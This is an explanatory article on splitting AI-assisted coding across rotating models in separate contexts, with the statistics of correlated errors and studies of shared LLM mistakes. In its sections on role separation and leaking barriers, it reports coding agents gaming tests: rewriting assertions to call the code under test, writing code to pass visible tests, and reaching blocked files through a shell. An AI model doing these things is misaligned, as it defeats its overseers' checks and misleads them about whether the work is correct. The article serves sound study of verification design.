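# Using different AI models and separate contexts to write, test and validate code

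## What is the practice, and how is it carried out?

Some software developers who program with AI divide the work among several models. One model writes the program, another strengthens its tests, and a third tests the finished program without seeing its code. Each model starts in a new session with no record of the others' conversations, and the models switch roles from one task to the next. The practice has no settled name. Contieri lists "Rotating Model Roles" as one of several names in *AI Coding Tip 029*, while the database specialist Ozar calls his version adversarial development in *Miscellaneous Thoughts About Building Stuff with AI in July 2026* (2026). The idea is older than AI. Textbooks have long advised programmers against testing their own programs, and standards for critical software require verification independent of development, as Sion and April recount in *Who Verifies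 the Builder?* (2026).

The practice uses large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce new text in response to a request. A coding agent is a large language model with tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands. A model family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini.

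A model's context is everything it can read while it works. According to Anthropic, the context in a coding session includes every message, every file the model opens and the output of every command. A fresh context is a new session that contains none of the conversation that produced the work. Nothing carries over from a past session unless a person or a program adds it to the new one, so a new session should, in principle, remove the earlier reasoning completely.

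A specification is the written description of what a program must do. A unit test automatically checks one small part of the program by supplying an input, running the code and comparing the output with the right answer. The test oracle is the part of the test that holds the right answer, usually an assertion, which is a line of code that fails if the output differs. Sion and April write a test as a pair (x, o), where x is the input and o is the oracle. A model can choose a good input and still get the oracle wrong.

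### A wrong discount that passes its tests

Tsiokos, in *Circular Validation*, works through a case from online retail. A shop lets customers filter products by discount, and a customer who picks 25% should see nothing with a smaller discount. The shop's acceptance criteria, which serve as the specification, define the discount as

(original price − current price) / original price × 100.

The code divides by the current price instead of the original price. For an item cut from $100 to $80, the correct discount is 20/100, or 20%. The faulty code computes 20/80, or 25%, so the item appears in a list where it doesn't belong.

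If d is the true discount as a fraction, the faulty code computes d/(1 − d). This equals 0.25 when d is 0.20, so the filter wrongly shows every item with a true discount of at least 20% but less than 25%. It happens to handle other items correctly. A true 10% becomes 11.1%, which the filter still hides, and a true 50% becomes 100%, which it still shows. A tester who tried the filter on only those two items would find nothing wrong.

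Now suppose the model that wrote this code also writes the tests. If it took "discount" to mean the saving as a share of the sale price, it will write a test that requires 25% for the item cut from $100 to $80, and the test will pass. Tsiokos describes how the same thing can happen when an AI assistant reads the finished code and copies its arithmetic into the expected answers. A team he advises shipped a discount error this way. Its tests covered 94% of the code and every build passed, but support tickets arrived within a week. *TDD inside the agent loop* reports that agents often write the implementation before the tests, even when told to do the reverse.

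Sion and April describe the general case using S for the specification and Ŝ for the builder's interpretation of it. The builder derives both the program and its tests from Ŝ, and keeps editing until the program passes. If Ŝ differs from S, the program and tests are both wrong but agree with each other, so the test results don't reveal the error. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExecCritic* that more tests from the same session may not help. In their example, a bug appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks the empty list repairs and tests only the other cases, then concludes that the bug is gone.

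### The rotation, pass by pass

Teams differ in the details, but a full rotation starts with a specification and goes through building, testing, validation and repair before a new round begins. For the discount filter, a team might have Claude build the code, GPT improve the tests and Gemini validate the result.

The first step is to write a specification. For larger features, Anthropic suggests that developers have the model interview them and write the specification, then open a fresh session to build from it. Anthropic wants this document to list the files and interfaces that the work will touch, say what the feature will not cover, and close with a way to test the feature as a whole. Ozar has one company's model write the specification and another's review it. Sion and April propose adding a Verification Contract, which breaks each requirement into claims that a test could disprove and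 lists the evidence each claim needs. For the shop, one claim might be that the 25% filter shows no item discounted by less than a quarter of its original price. A person approves the contract before any code is written. Sion and April's experiment did not test the contract; its verifiers worked from the plain specification.

Every later role reads this document, so an error in it would spread into everything downstream. For this reason, when Anthropic built a system for producing whole applications, it instructed the planner model, which expands a short request into a specification, to avoid detailed technical choices. A specification error that misleads several checkers at once is a common-mode fault, and changing models does not remove it. The shop's specification is sound, however. It gives the formula but no worked example.

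In the build pass, Claude receives the specification and the project's files, then writes the filter and some tests. It divides the price cut by the current price. Its tests require 25% for the item cut from $100 to $80, and they pass. Sion and April would use these tests to aid development, but would never treat them alone as evidence that the program is ready.

GPT then starts the test-improvement pass in a new session. In the two-phase version that Sion and April use, it is first given only the specification and the program's interface (the function names, inputs and outputs). It works out from the formula that an item cut from $100 to $75 has a 25% discount, and that the $80 item has a 20% discount and must stay hidden. Tsiokos's own specification-based tests use the same prices, and both fail on the faulty code, which computes 33.33% for the $75 item and lists the $80 one. The process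 then freezes the new tests so that GPT can't change them in response to anything it reads later.

GPT reads the code and Claude's tests only after writing its own. (Several experiments have measured whether a test writer should see the code at all.) GPT finds that Claude's test requires 25% where its own requires 20%. It also sees that the code would divide by zero if an item were free, so it adds a test that an item cut from $100 to $0 has a discount of 100%. That case is hard to think of without having seen that the code uses the wrong divisor.

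For black-box validation, Gemini receives the specification and a running copy of the shop, but not the source code. The evaluator in Anthropic's application-building system similarly clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and also tests the program's interfaces and database state. Gemini sets the filter to 25% and finds the $80 item in the list with "25%" beside it. It calculates 20% from the formula and reports the setting, the item and what appeared on the screen. The frozen tests have already caught this fault, but a validator can also catch faults outside the function under test, such as a button labeled 25% that sends the filter a threshold of 10%. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) lets such a validator pass a requirement only if it has run a check that demonstrates the requirement is met, not if it has merely looked and noticed no problem.

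Both sets of findings go back to Claude for repair, and only Claude edits the program. *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, has the same rule and gives reviewers read-only access. Yan (2026), writing in *Multi-Agents* for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also favors a single writer, because agents that edit in parallel make small choices that conflict. In Sion and April's procedure, the builder receives a counterexample with the input, the observed behavior and the requirement it violates. The builder does not receive a proposed fix or the test's code, since a builder that can read the tests may write a program that passes them without meeting the rest of the specification. So Claude learns that the shop lists an item cut from $100 to $80 under the 25% filter. It checks its formula against the specification, changes the divisor and corrects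 its own tests, and then every frozen test runs again.

Once the test suite passes, GPT can use mutation analysis to measure how well it detects errors. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the program, called a mutant, and checks whether any test fails. Suppose the repaired filter keeps items with a discount of at least 25%, and the mutant keeps only those with more than 25%. No test has yet put the $75 item, which has a discount of exactly 25%, through the filter, so the mutant passes every test. GPT then adds a test that the item must appear.

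These loops need a limit. Sion and April allow three rounds of counterexamples, and Tao and colleagues allow five revisions after the first attempt. If a reviewer finds bugs three rounds in a row, Ozar stops, brings in a person and returns to the design. He once let an issue run through ten rounds, with serious bugs every time, before throwing the code away and starting again.

The next feature begins a new round with the roles changed. If the shop now wants to sort products by discount, GPT might build, Gemini improve the tests and Claude validate. Claude has to start a new session because its old one still contains its reasoning about the formula. The frozen tests stay in the suite. Contieri suggests changing the pairings every few months and recording which model handled each stage, so that repeated oversights become visible. In July 2026, Ozar had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write code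 for Claude to review, having done the opposite a month earlier. Both adjust the roles as the stronger model changes. Rotating on every feature has another purpose, to avoid leaving one model family permanently in charge of checking for errors it may be prone to miss, but it sometimes gives a weaker model a job that a stronger one would have done better.

### What each role may see

The separation depends on what each role can read. Sion and April set conditions for their builder and verifier, and the table extends these conditions to the full rotation.

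| Role | Specification | Source code | Existing tests | Running program | Earlier conversation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Yes | Yes | Its own and any supplied with the task | Yes | No planning chat | It needs working material, but hidden tests would become a target |
| Test improver, before reading the code | Yes | Interface only | No | No | No | Expected answers must come from the specification |
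| Test improver, after its first tests are frozen | Yes | Read-only | Yes | Yes | No | The code reveals gaps, and frozen answers cannot drift toward it |
| Black-box validator | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | It judges what a user would meet |
| Builder during repair | Yes | Yes | Its own, plus counterexamples | Yes | Its own only | It must reproduce the fault, and it knows why it made its choices |

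The row for the test improver is strict, even though improving a suite seems to require reading it, because the existing suite in the shop example contains the wrong answer. A model that reads the suite first would be given "25%" as an established fact.

Practice varies in how much the test writer or reviewer sees. 8th Light's *Teaching the Agent Our Craft* describes a project where the test writer sees none of the implementation. Anthropic recommends a code reviewer that sees the change and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning behind the change. Yan also withholds the specification, arguing that a reviewer who has to work backward from the code can question the user's instructions, such as a request for an insecure design. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of those instructions to filter the findings. A reviewer without the specification might well object to the discount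 formula, because shops normally quote discounts against the original price and it would not know what this shop had asked for.

### How the barriers leak

Telling an agent not to look at the implementation offers weak protection. In *Black Box Testing*, ezyang observes that coding tools often load the implementation file by default, or the agent opens it to find out how to call a function. The same note says that Sonnet 3.7, an older Claude model, tended to remove apparent redundancy from test files. In the shop, the model might replace the number 20 in a test with a call to the shop's own discount function. The test would then compare the function with itself and pass whatever formula the function used.

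An agent whose file-reading tool is blocked can still read a file through a shell command or a short script, and guidance from the University of Vermont warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The operating system should therefore enforce the limits, as UT Austin course material on agent permissions recommends. Some research teams remove the files from the agent's environment. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) keeps hidden tests on a separate storage volume that the builder's environment never mounts, and makes the visible tests read-only. To hide code from test writers, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) keeps the interfaces but replaces the function bodies with placeholders that stop with an "implementation hidden" error. Its sandbox can reach only the model provider over the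 network, so the agent cannot download the missing code. A running program can also expose its code. For example, a web page sends its JavaScript to the browser, where a validator with developer tools can read it.

The builder's misreading can also reach a separate context through ordinary text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start a subagent, a helper with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the helper does not see the main conversation, but it does receive a task message written by the main session and, by default, the project's instruction files and a summary of recent changes. If the task message asks it to confirm that the item cut from $100 to $80 shows 25%, the message passes on the wrong answer. A "fork," another kind of helper, inherits the whole conversation, so it does not start with a fresh context. A new session opened by hand may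 also receive the misreading, because Claude Code loads project instructions and automatically saved memory before the user types anything, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The UT Austin slides on review advise against giving a reviewer the builder's transcript or diagnosis, which would bias the reviewer toward the builder's conclusions. The person running the rotation can write the handoff instead. A validator needs the specification, the address of the running shop and perhaps a login.

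### When code and test disagree

GPT's test requires 20% and Claude's requires 25% for the same item. To settle this, the developer or the agents find the clause in the specification that covers the case and compute the answer from it. The fourth acceptance criterion contains the formula, which gives 20%, so the code and Claude's tests have to change.

The newer test is not always right. Sion and April let their builder reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. When a builder refused to change working code, they discovered that their test-running software called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed on every program, including correct ones. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. Builders that simply comply can do damage. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a web page with an animated counter, which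 a reference screenshot had caught mid-count at "104+". An agent rebuilding the page put in "104+" as permanent text instead of a working counter.

Sometimes the specification does not decide the matter. For example, an item cut from $80 to $60.10 is discounted by 24.875%, but a label that rounds to whole numbers shows 25%. Under a literal reading of the formula, the item would not appear under the 25% filter, but the shop may want the list to match the labels, and the criteria do not mention rounding. The person responsible for the requirement has to choose, and the choice goes into the specification, with this item as a worked example, before the code or the tests change. Such gaps seem to be common even in careful specifications. In Sion and April's study, verifiers working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent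 Harnesses* instructs its validator to withhold approval when a requirement is ambiguous and the builder may have picked the wrong reading.

A majority vote among three models can choose the wrong answer. On the rounding question, a vote would show which reading is more common among models, but the shop's owner may want the other one. On the formula, if two of the three voters have read Claude's code and accepted it, the incorrect 25% wins by two to one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which two graders that approve everything agree 100% of the time. The value of agreement depends on how often the voters fail together, which a formula for joint failure can express.

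Extra opinions are more useful on questions of fact than on questions of intent. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu has independent agents repeatedly check whether an alleged bug really occurs, and finds that this substantially reduces false alarms. More observers can establish whether the $80 item appears on the screen, but not how the shop wants to round.

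### Context, model and evidence

A rotation usually changes three things together: the context a checker starts from, the model that does the checking, and the evidence it examines, such as the source code, the specification or the running program. A developer can also change them one at a time. Asking Claude to review its code in a new session changes only the context. Pasting the whole conversation and the code into GPT changes only the model. Asking Claude to open the shop in a browser and check the filtered list, while staying in its original session, changes only the evidence.

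None of these changes is certain to catch the wrong discount. A new session doesn't contain Claude's reasoning, but the model may still accept the code and the test that requires 25% without checking them. GPT may or may not be less prone to this mistake than Claude, and Claude's explanation could persuade it in either case. The browser shows the price and the percentage side by side, but a checker that still calculates the discount as a share of the sale price will approve the 25%. The most direct remedy in this case is to make the checker calculate the answer from the written formula before it sees any other answer, which any of the models could do.

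For this reason, Tao and colleagues define "independent" narrowly. In their system it means that the test writer works in a separate context and that the agent repairing the code cannot edit the tests. It does not mean that the test writer and the repairing agent make statistically independent errors, since both start from the same underlying model and could misread the request in the same way. Sion and April try to isolate the effect of the model by giving the same instructions and materials to two verifiers, one running on the builder's own model and the other on a model from another provider. They acknowledge that the two models may differ in ability as well as in family, and that they cannot tell from a single pair which difference produced the result.

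## How much does a second checker help when errors are correlated?

Two reviewers who each miss one bug in five will together miss one in 25 only if their misses are independent. Engineers ran into the problem of correlated errors decades before AI wrote code, when they had several teams each write the same program to make software more reliable.

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. N is the number of versions. The finished programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a small program called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. The idea dates from 1978, and cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It came from hardware, where a spare part can take over from one that has worn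 out. An exact copy of a program doesn't provide this protection, because it contains the same mistakes as the original.

Advocates also hoped to use agreement between versions as a test oracle. A team could run two versions on thousands of inputs, without working out the right answers, and assume the output was correct wherever the versions agreed. A developer who accepts code because two models approve of it is reasoning in much the same way.

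All of this depended on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes the other's failure on it neither more nor less likely. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program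 that had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

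Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works on paper but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Programmers at universities 3,000 miles apart had the same gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Knight and Leveson blamed these gaps for the mistakes, rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

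Redundancy still helped. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, report that a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on 0.004%. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

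Knight and Leveson wrote their reply because the experiment had angered proponents of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis, one of its inventors, and his former students. These critics objected that the programmers were students following a casual process, that the problem was small and that the testing was too light. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none. A later NASA-sponsored experiment at four universities, with one of the critics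 on the team, also found that programs did not fail independently. The objection about size is harder to dismiss, because the longest version had only about a thousand lines and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs.

Later work found fewer joint failures. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reported on 34 teams in Hong Kong that wrote the same aircraft navigation program as the NASA teams. In 100,000 tests, two versions failed together 57 times, and three never did. The NASA versions had produced 21,173 joint failures of two versions and 372 of three or more, in about nine times as many tests. Cai and colleagues attribute the reduction to a stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure.

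Overall, the failures in their data were close to independent. Only four of the 34 versions failed, and their individual failure counts would predict about 63 joint failures by chance, compared with the 57 that occurred. However, one pair had related faults and failed together 25 times, when chance would predict about eight. Four failing versions are too few to be conclusive, but the contrast with the NASA project suggests that a clear specification can prevent many of the shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers and again rejected independence.

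### Why separate work does not make errors independent

A year before the Knight and Leveson paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why versions written in complete isolation should still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) later applied the same mathematics to finding bugs, since some bugs are harder to find than others. This is the form that matters for checking AI-written code.

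Let X be a bug picked at random from those that a builder leaves in its programs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a certain kind of checker misses the particular bug x. A kind of checker might be Claude reviewing code in a fresh session with a fixed set of instructions. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same review can turn out differently each time, and θ(x) is the share of many repeated reviews that would miss x. The checker's average miss rate is

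p = E[θ(X)],

where E stands for the average over all bugs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

Now run the review twice, in separate sessions, so that neither review can influence the other. For a given bug x, the probability that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all the bugs gives

P(both miss) = E[θ(X)²].

The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs from bug to bug. By definition, Var(θ) = E[θ(X)²] − p². Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

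P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ).

The p² term is the chance that both checkers would miss a bug if their errors were independent. The variance term can't be negative, so two checkers of the same kind can't do better on average than independent ones, and they do as well only if every bug is equally hard to find.

Two reviews can have correlated results even with no contact between them. When one review misses a bug, the bug is probably a hard one, so the other review is more likely to miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two equally likely conditions. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other, 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of tosses, compared with 25% if the results were independent.

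That gap is small because 40% and 60% are close together. It can be very large when most cases are easy and a few are hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's software examples, majority voting among five versions fails about a hundred times less often than a single version, but a calculation that assumed independence would give an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times.

Voting can even make failure more likely. Suppose 60% of the versions programmers might write would fail on a certain input. A single version, picked at random, then has a 60% chance of failing on it, while a majority vote has a 64.8% chance with three versions and a 68.3% chance with five. Voting has the same effect when most models misread an ambiguous specification.

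The formula also assumes that the reviews are separate. If one reviewer reads the other's verdict, or both read the builder's explanation, their misses may overlap more than Var(θ) implies. If the checker can compare the program only with the specification, it will always miss an error in the specification (θ(x) = 1), so repeating the review won't help.

### Checkers of two different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. For checkers, suppose that kind A misses bug x with probability θA(x) and kind B misses it with probability θB(x). If they work separately, both miss it with probability θA(x) × θB(x). The covariance of the two is the average of this product minus the product of the averages, so

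P(both miss) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if bugs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair catches more bugs than two independent checkers would.

Two checkers who use different methods can miss fewer faults together than they would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signaling software, in which researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. 27 students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing the program. In one of the programs, the code readers missed a certain fault 81% of the time and the testers 28%. For another fault, the figures were 15% and 94%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code readers would miss 25.3% of that program's faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If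 the code reader's and tester's errors had been independent, that last figure would have been 21.7%.

In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but one reader and one tester were still the best pair. They missed 19.9% of the faults, compared with 23.5% for two readers and 28.2% for two testers.

People who read code and people who run it see different evidence, so these results don't show that two models reading the same code would complement each other as well. Negative covariance seems rare for whole programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues' review, covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

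### A worked example

Suppose a builder leaves 1,000 bugs in its programs, of which 800 are easy to find and 200 are hard. Checker A misses 5% of the easy bugs and 80% of the hard ones. That comes to 40 easy and 160 hard, or 200 bugs in all, so its miss rate is 20%. (The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic works the same way for real ones.)

Two separate runs of A both miss 800 × 0.05² = 2 easy bugs and 200 × 0.8² = 128 hard ones. That is 130 bugs, or 13%, where independence would give 0.2² = 4%. The variance accounts for the difference:

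Var(θ) = 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20)² = 0.09,

and 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Put another way, once A has missed a bug, another run of A will miss it 65% of the time.

Checker B misses 15% of the easy bugs and 40% of the hard ones. Like A, it misses 20% overall, so a test of average accuracy would not distinguish the two. But if B replaces the repeat run, A and B together miss only 6 easy bugs and 64 hard ones, or 7% of the total. B helps because it is better than A at finding the kind of bugs A misses. Both checkers still miss hard bugs more often than easy ones, so the covariance between their misses remains positive, at 0.03.

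Even a weaker checker can be worth adding. Checker C misses 30% of the easy bugs and 50% of the hard ones, or 34% overall, so A is the better choice if only one checker can be used. But using A and C together lowers the joint miss rate to 9.2%, compared with 13% for running A twice.

The table adds two more candidates. D comes from a different model but is just as bad as A at finding hard bugs, while E is better at finding hard bugs than easy ones.

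| Partner for A | Easy bugs it misses | Hard bugs it misses | All bugs it misses | Bugs that A and the partner both miss | Joint miss rate under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 5% | 80% | 20% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| B | 15% | 40% | 20% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 34% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| D | 30% | 80% | 40% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| E | 22% | 12% | 20% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Only E's errors have a negative covariance with A's, so only that pair misses fewer bugs than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Pairing A with D works less well than pairing A with itself, so choosing a different model doesn't guarantee an improvement. To choose well, a developer would need to know how many of A's missed bugs each candidate finds, which an overall accuracy score doesn't measure.

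### False alarms, harmful repairs and cost

The example counts only missed bugs. Suppose a team checks 1,000 programs, where 800 are correct and 200 have one bug each, with the same mix of easy and hard bugs as before. A alone lets 40 faulty programs through. A and B together let 14 through, so adding B catches 26 more.

If each checker also raises a false alarm on 10% of correct programs, A alone produces 80 false alarms. B also produces 80, and if they are independent of A's, 72 of them are on programs that A had passed. The team has to investigate those 72 to gain its 26 extra catches. Correlated false alarms reduce this extra work because more of B's false alarms are on programs A has already flagged. The same differences that help B find new bugs may also lead it to raise new false alarms.

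One way to reduce false alarms is to act only on defects that both checkers report. That would cut the false alarms from 80 to 8 if they are independent. But a bug then gets through if either checker misses it, which happens for 20% + 20% − 7% = 33% of bugs with A and B, and 20% + 20% − 13% = 27% with two runs of A. Under this rule, the more similar pair finds more bugs. Littlewood and colleagues similarly warn that when three programs decide by majority vote, more diversity does not always make the system more reliable.

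Part of the analysis by Littlewood and colleagues also assumes that every fault found is successfully removed. In practice, an AI model that responds to a false alarm may break a working program. In the example, if changes prompted by B's false alarms break more than 26 of the 800 correct programs (3.25%), the team ends up with more faulty programs than if it had used A alone. A second run of A catches only 14 more faulty programs, so the limit falls to 14 broken programs (1.75%).

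The example also treats all bugs as equally serious, although a misaligned label matters less than a wrong charge to a customer's card. A checker that finds many minor faults may improve reliability very little.

Each review also takes money and time, including the time of whoever sorts through the reports. Each repeat of A helps less than the last, because the earlier runs have already caught most of the easy bugs. One run misses 20% of the bugs, two together miss 13%, three 10.2%, four 8.2% and five 6.6%. It takes five runs of A to catch more bugs than one run each of A and B. If B costs more than four times as much as A, those five runs also cost less.

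### Two calls against two calls

A team that adds a GPT review to its Claude review will probably find more bugs, but this doesn't show that changing models made the difference. Results vary from one review to the next, so a second review can find bugs the first missed even with the same model and instructions. Repeating a review is useless only if the checker finds the same bugs every time.

Suppose A is Claude and B is GPT. A single Claude review has a miss rate of 20%. Adding a second Claude review lowers it to 13%, while adding a GPT review instead lowers it to 7%, so the change of model accounts for six percentage points of the improvement. A fair experiment has to compare two Claude reviews with one review from each model, so that both arrangements use the same number of calls. All the reviews should have the same materials and start in fresh sessions, so that only the model differs.

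An experiment that tests a mixed pair of Claude and GPT reviews should also test two GPT reviews. In the example, two runs of B miss 18 easy bugs and 32 hard ones, or 5% of the total, compared with 7% for the mixed pair. A single run of B is no better on average than a single run of A, but A would miss most of the same bugs again, while B has a reasonable chance of finding the ones it missed on a second run. If Claude and GPT behave like A and B, an experiment that compared the mixed pair only with two Claude reviews would favor mixing, even though the team would do better to use GPT twice.

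Littlewood and colleagues proved that using one checker of each of two kinds works better than using either kind twice, if the two kinds differ and each works equally well when used twice. If one kind works better than the other when used twice, the same mathematics guarantees only that the mixed pair does at least as well as the worse kind used twice. A developer who doesn't know which model is stronger still has a reason to mix them.

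The answer may also depend on which model wrote the program, because reviewers can only find the bugs that the builder left. If Claude divided by the wrong price because it misunderstood what a discount is, a Claude reviewer may miss that bug nearly every time, yet do well on bugs that GPT introduces. Experiments with real review pairs therefore need to record the builder as well as the reviewers, and a team that rotates its builders can't assume that the best pair of reviewers for one builder will be the best for the next.

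## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A GPT review adds less to a Claude review if the two models often miss the same bugs. Researchers have measured shared mistakes most thoroughly on multiple-choice tests, where a computer can mark millions of answers. Since mid-2026, several groups have also measured them in programs, which is more relevant to developers.

### Wrong answers to the same questions

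*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third if both had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

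Models are likely to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because exam writers choose wrong options that look right. Errors in the answer key also increase measured agreement, since two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. Some of the agreement above chance therefore has little to do with how companies build their models.

On Helm, sharing a developer raised a pair's expected agreement by only about two percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it from 60% to about 74%. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added about seven points, a shared base architecture (the underlying design, such as Llama) about eight, and the same increase in accuracy about five. A team that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get a pair that agrees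 more often than average.

Agreement on the same wrong answer matters most between a builder and a test writer. In the shop example, if both expect 25%, the faulty code passes the test. If the test writer makes a different mistake and expects 80%, the test fails and somebody investigates. With two reviewers, it only matters whether both miss the bug, because then neither reports it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that reflects both kinds of overlap and corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by being good. Their measure, called CAPA, is

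κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that both models choose the same option, averaged over all the questions. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that they choose the same wrong option. Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

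Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. On both of their benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions. For example, the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different companies, had a κ of 0.04, while the instruction-following versions had a κ of 0.17. Similar instruction data may be the reason, but Goel and colleagues did not test this directly. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

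### What a change of family is worth

Reviewing code is more like judging a statement than choosing from a list. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from five families judge whether the same claims were true. Across five datasets, this gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. If one model accepts a false claim with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

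P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's result, with the covariance written in terms of the correlation. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen 9.3% of the time. Correlation accounts for the other four percentage points.

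Gorbett and colleagues compared model families using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family), and with a second type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters far more than whether they come from different families.

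The formula shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and with a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2%. But if the checker from the other family is a little worse and accepts 25%, both accept 9.5%, which removes nearly all the benefit.

A second model from the same family may help as much as one from a different family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for runs of different models. Errors from models in the same family were not measurably more alike than errors from models in different families.

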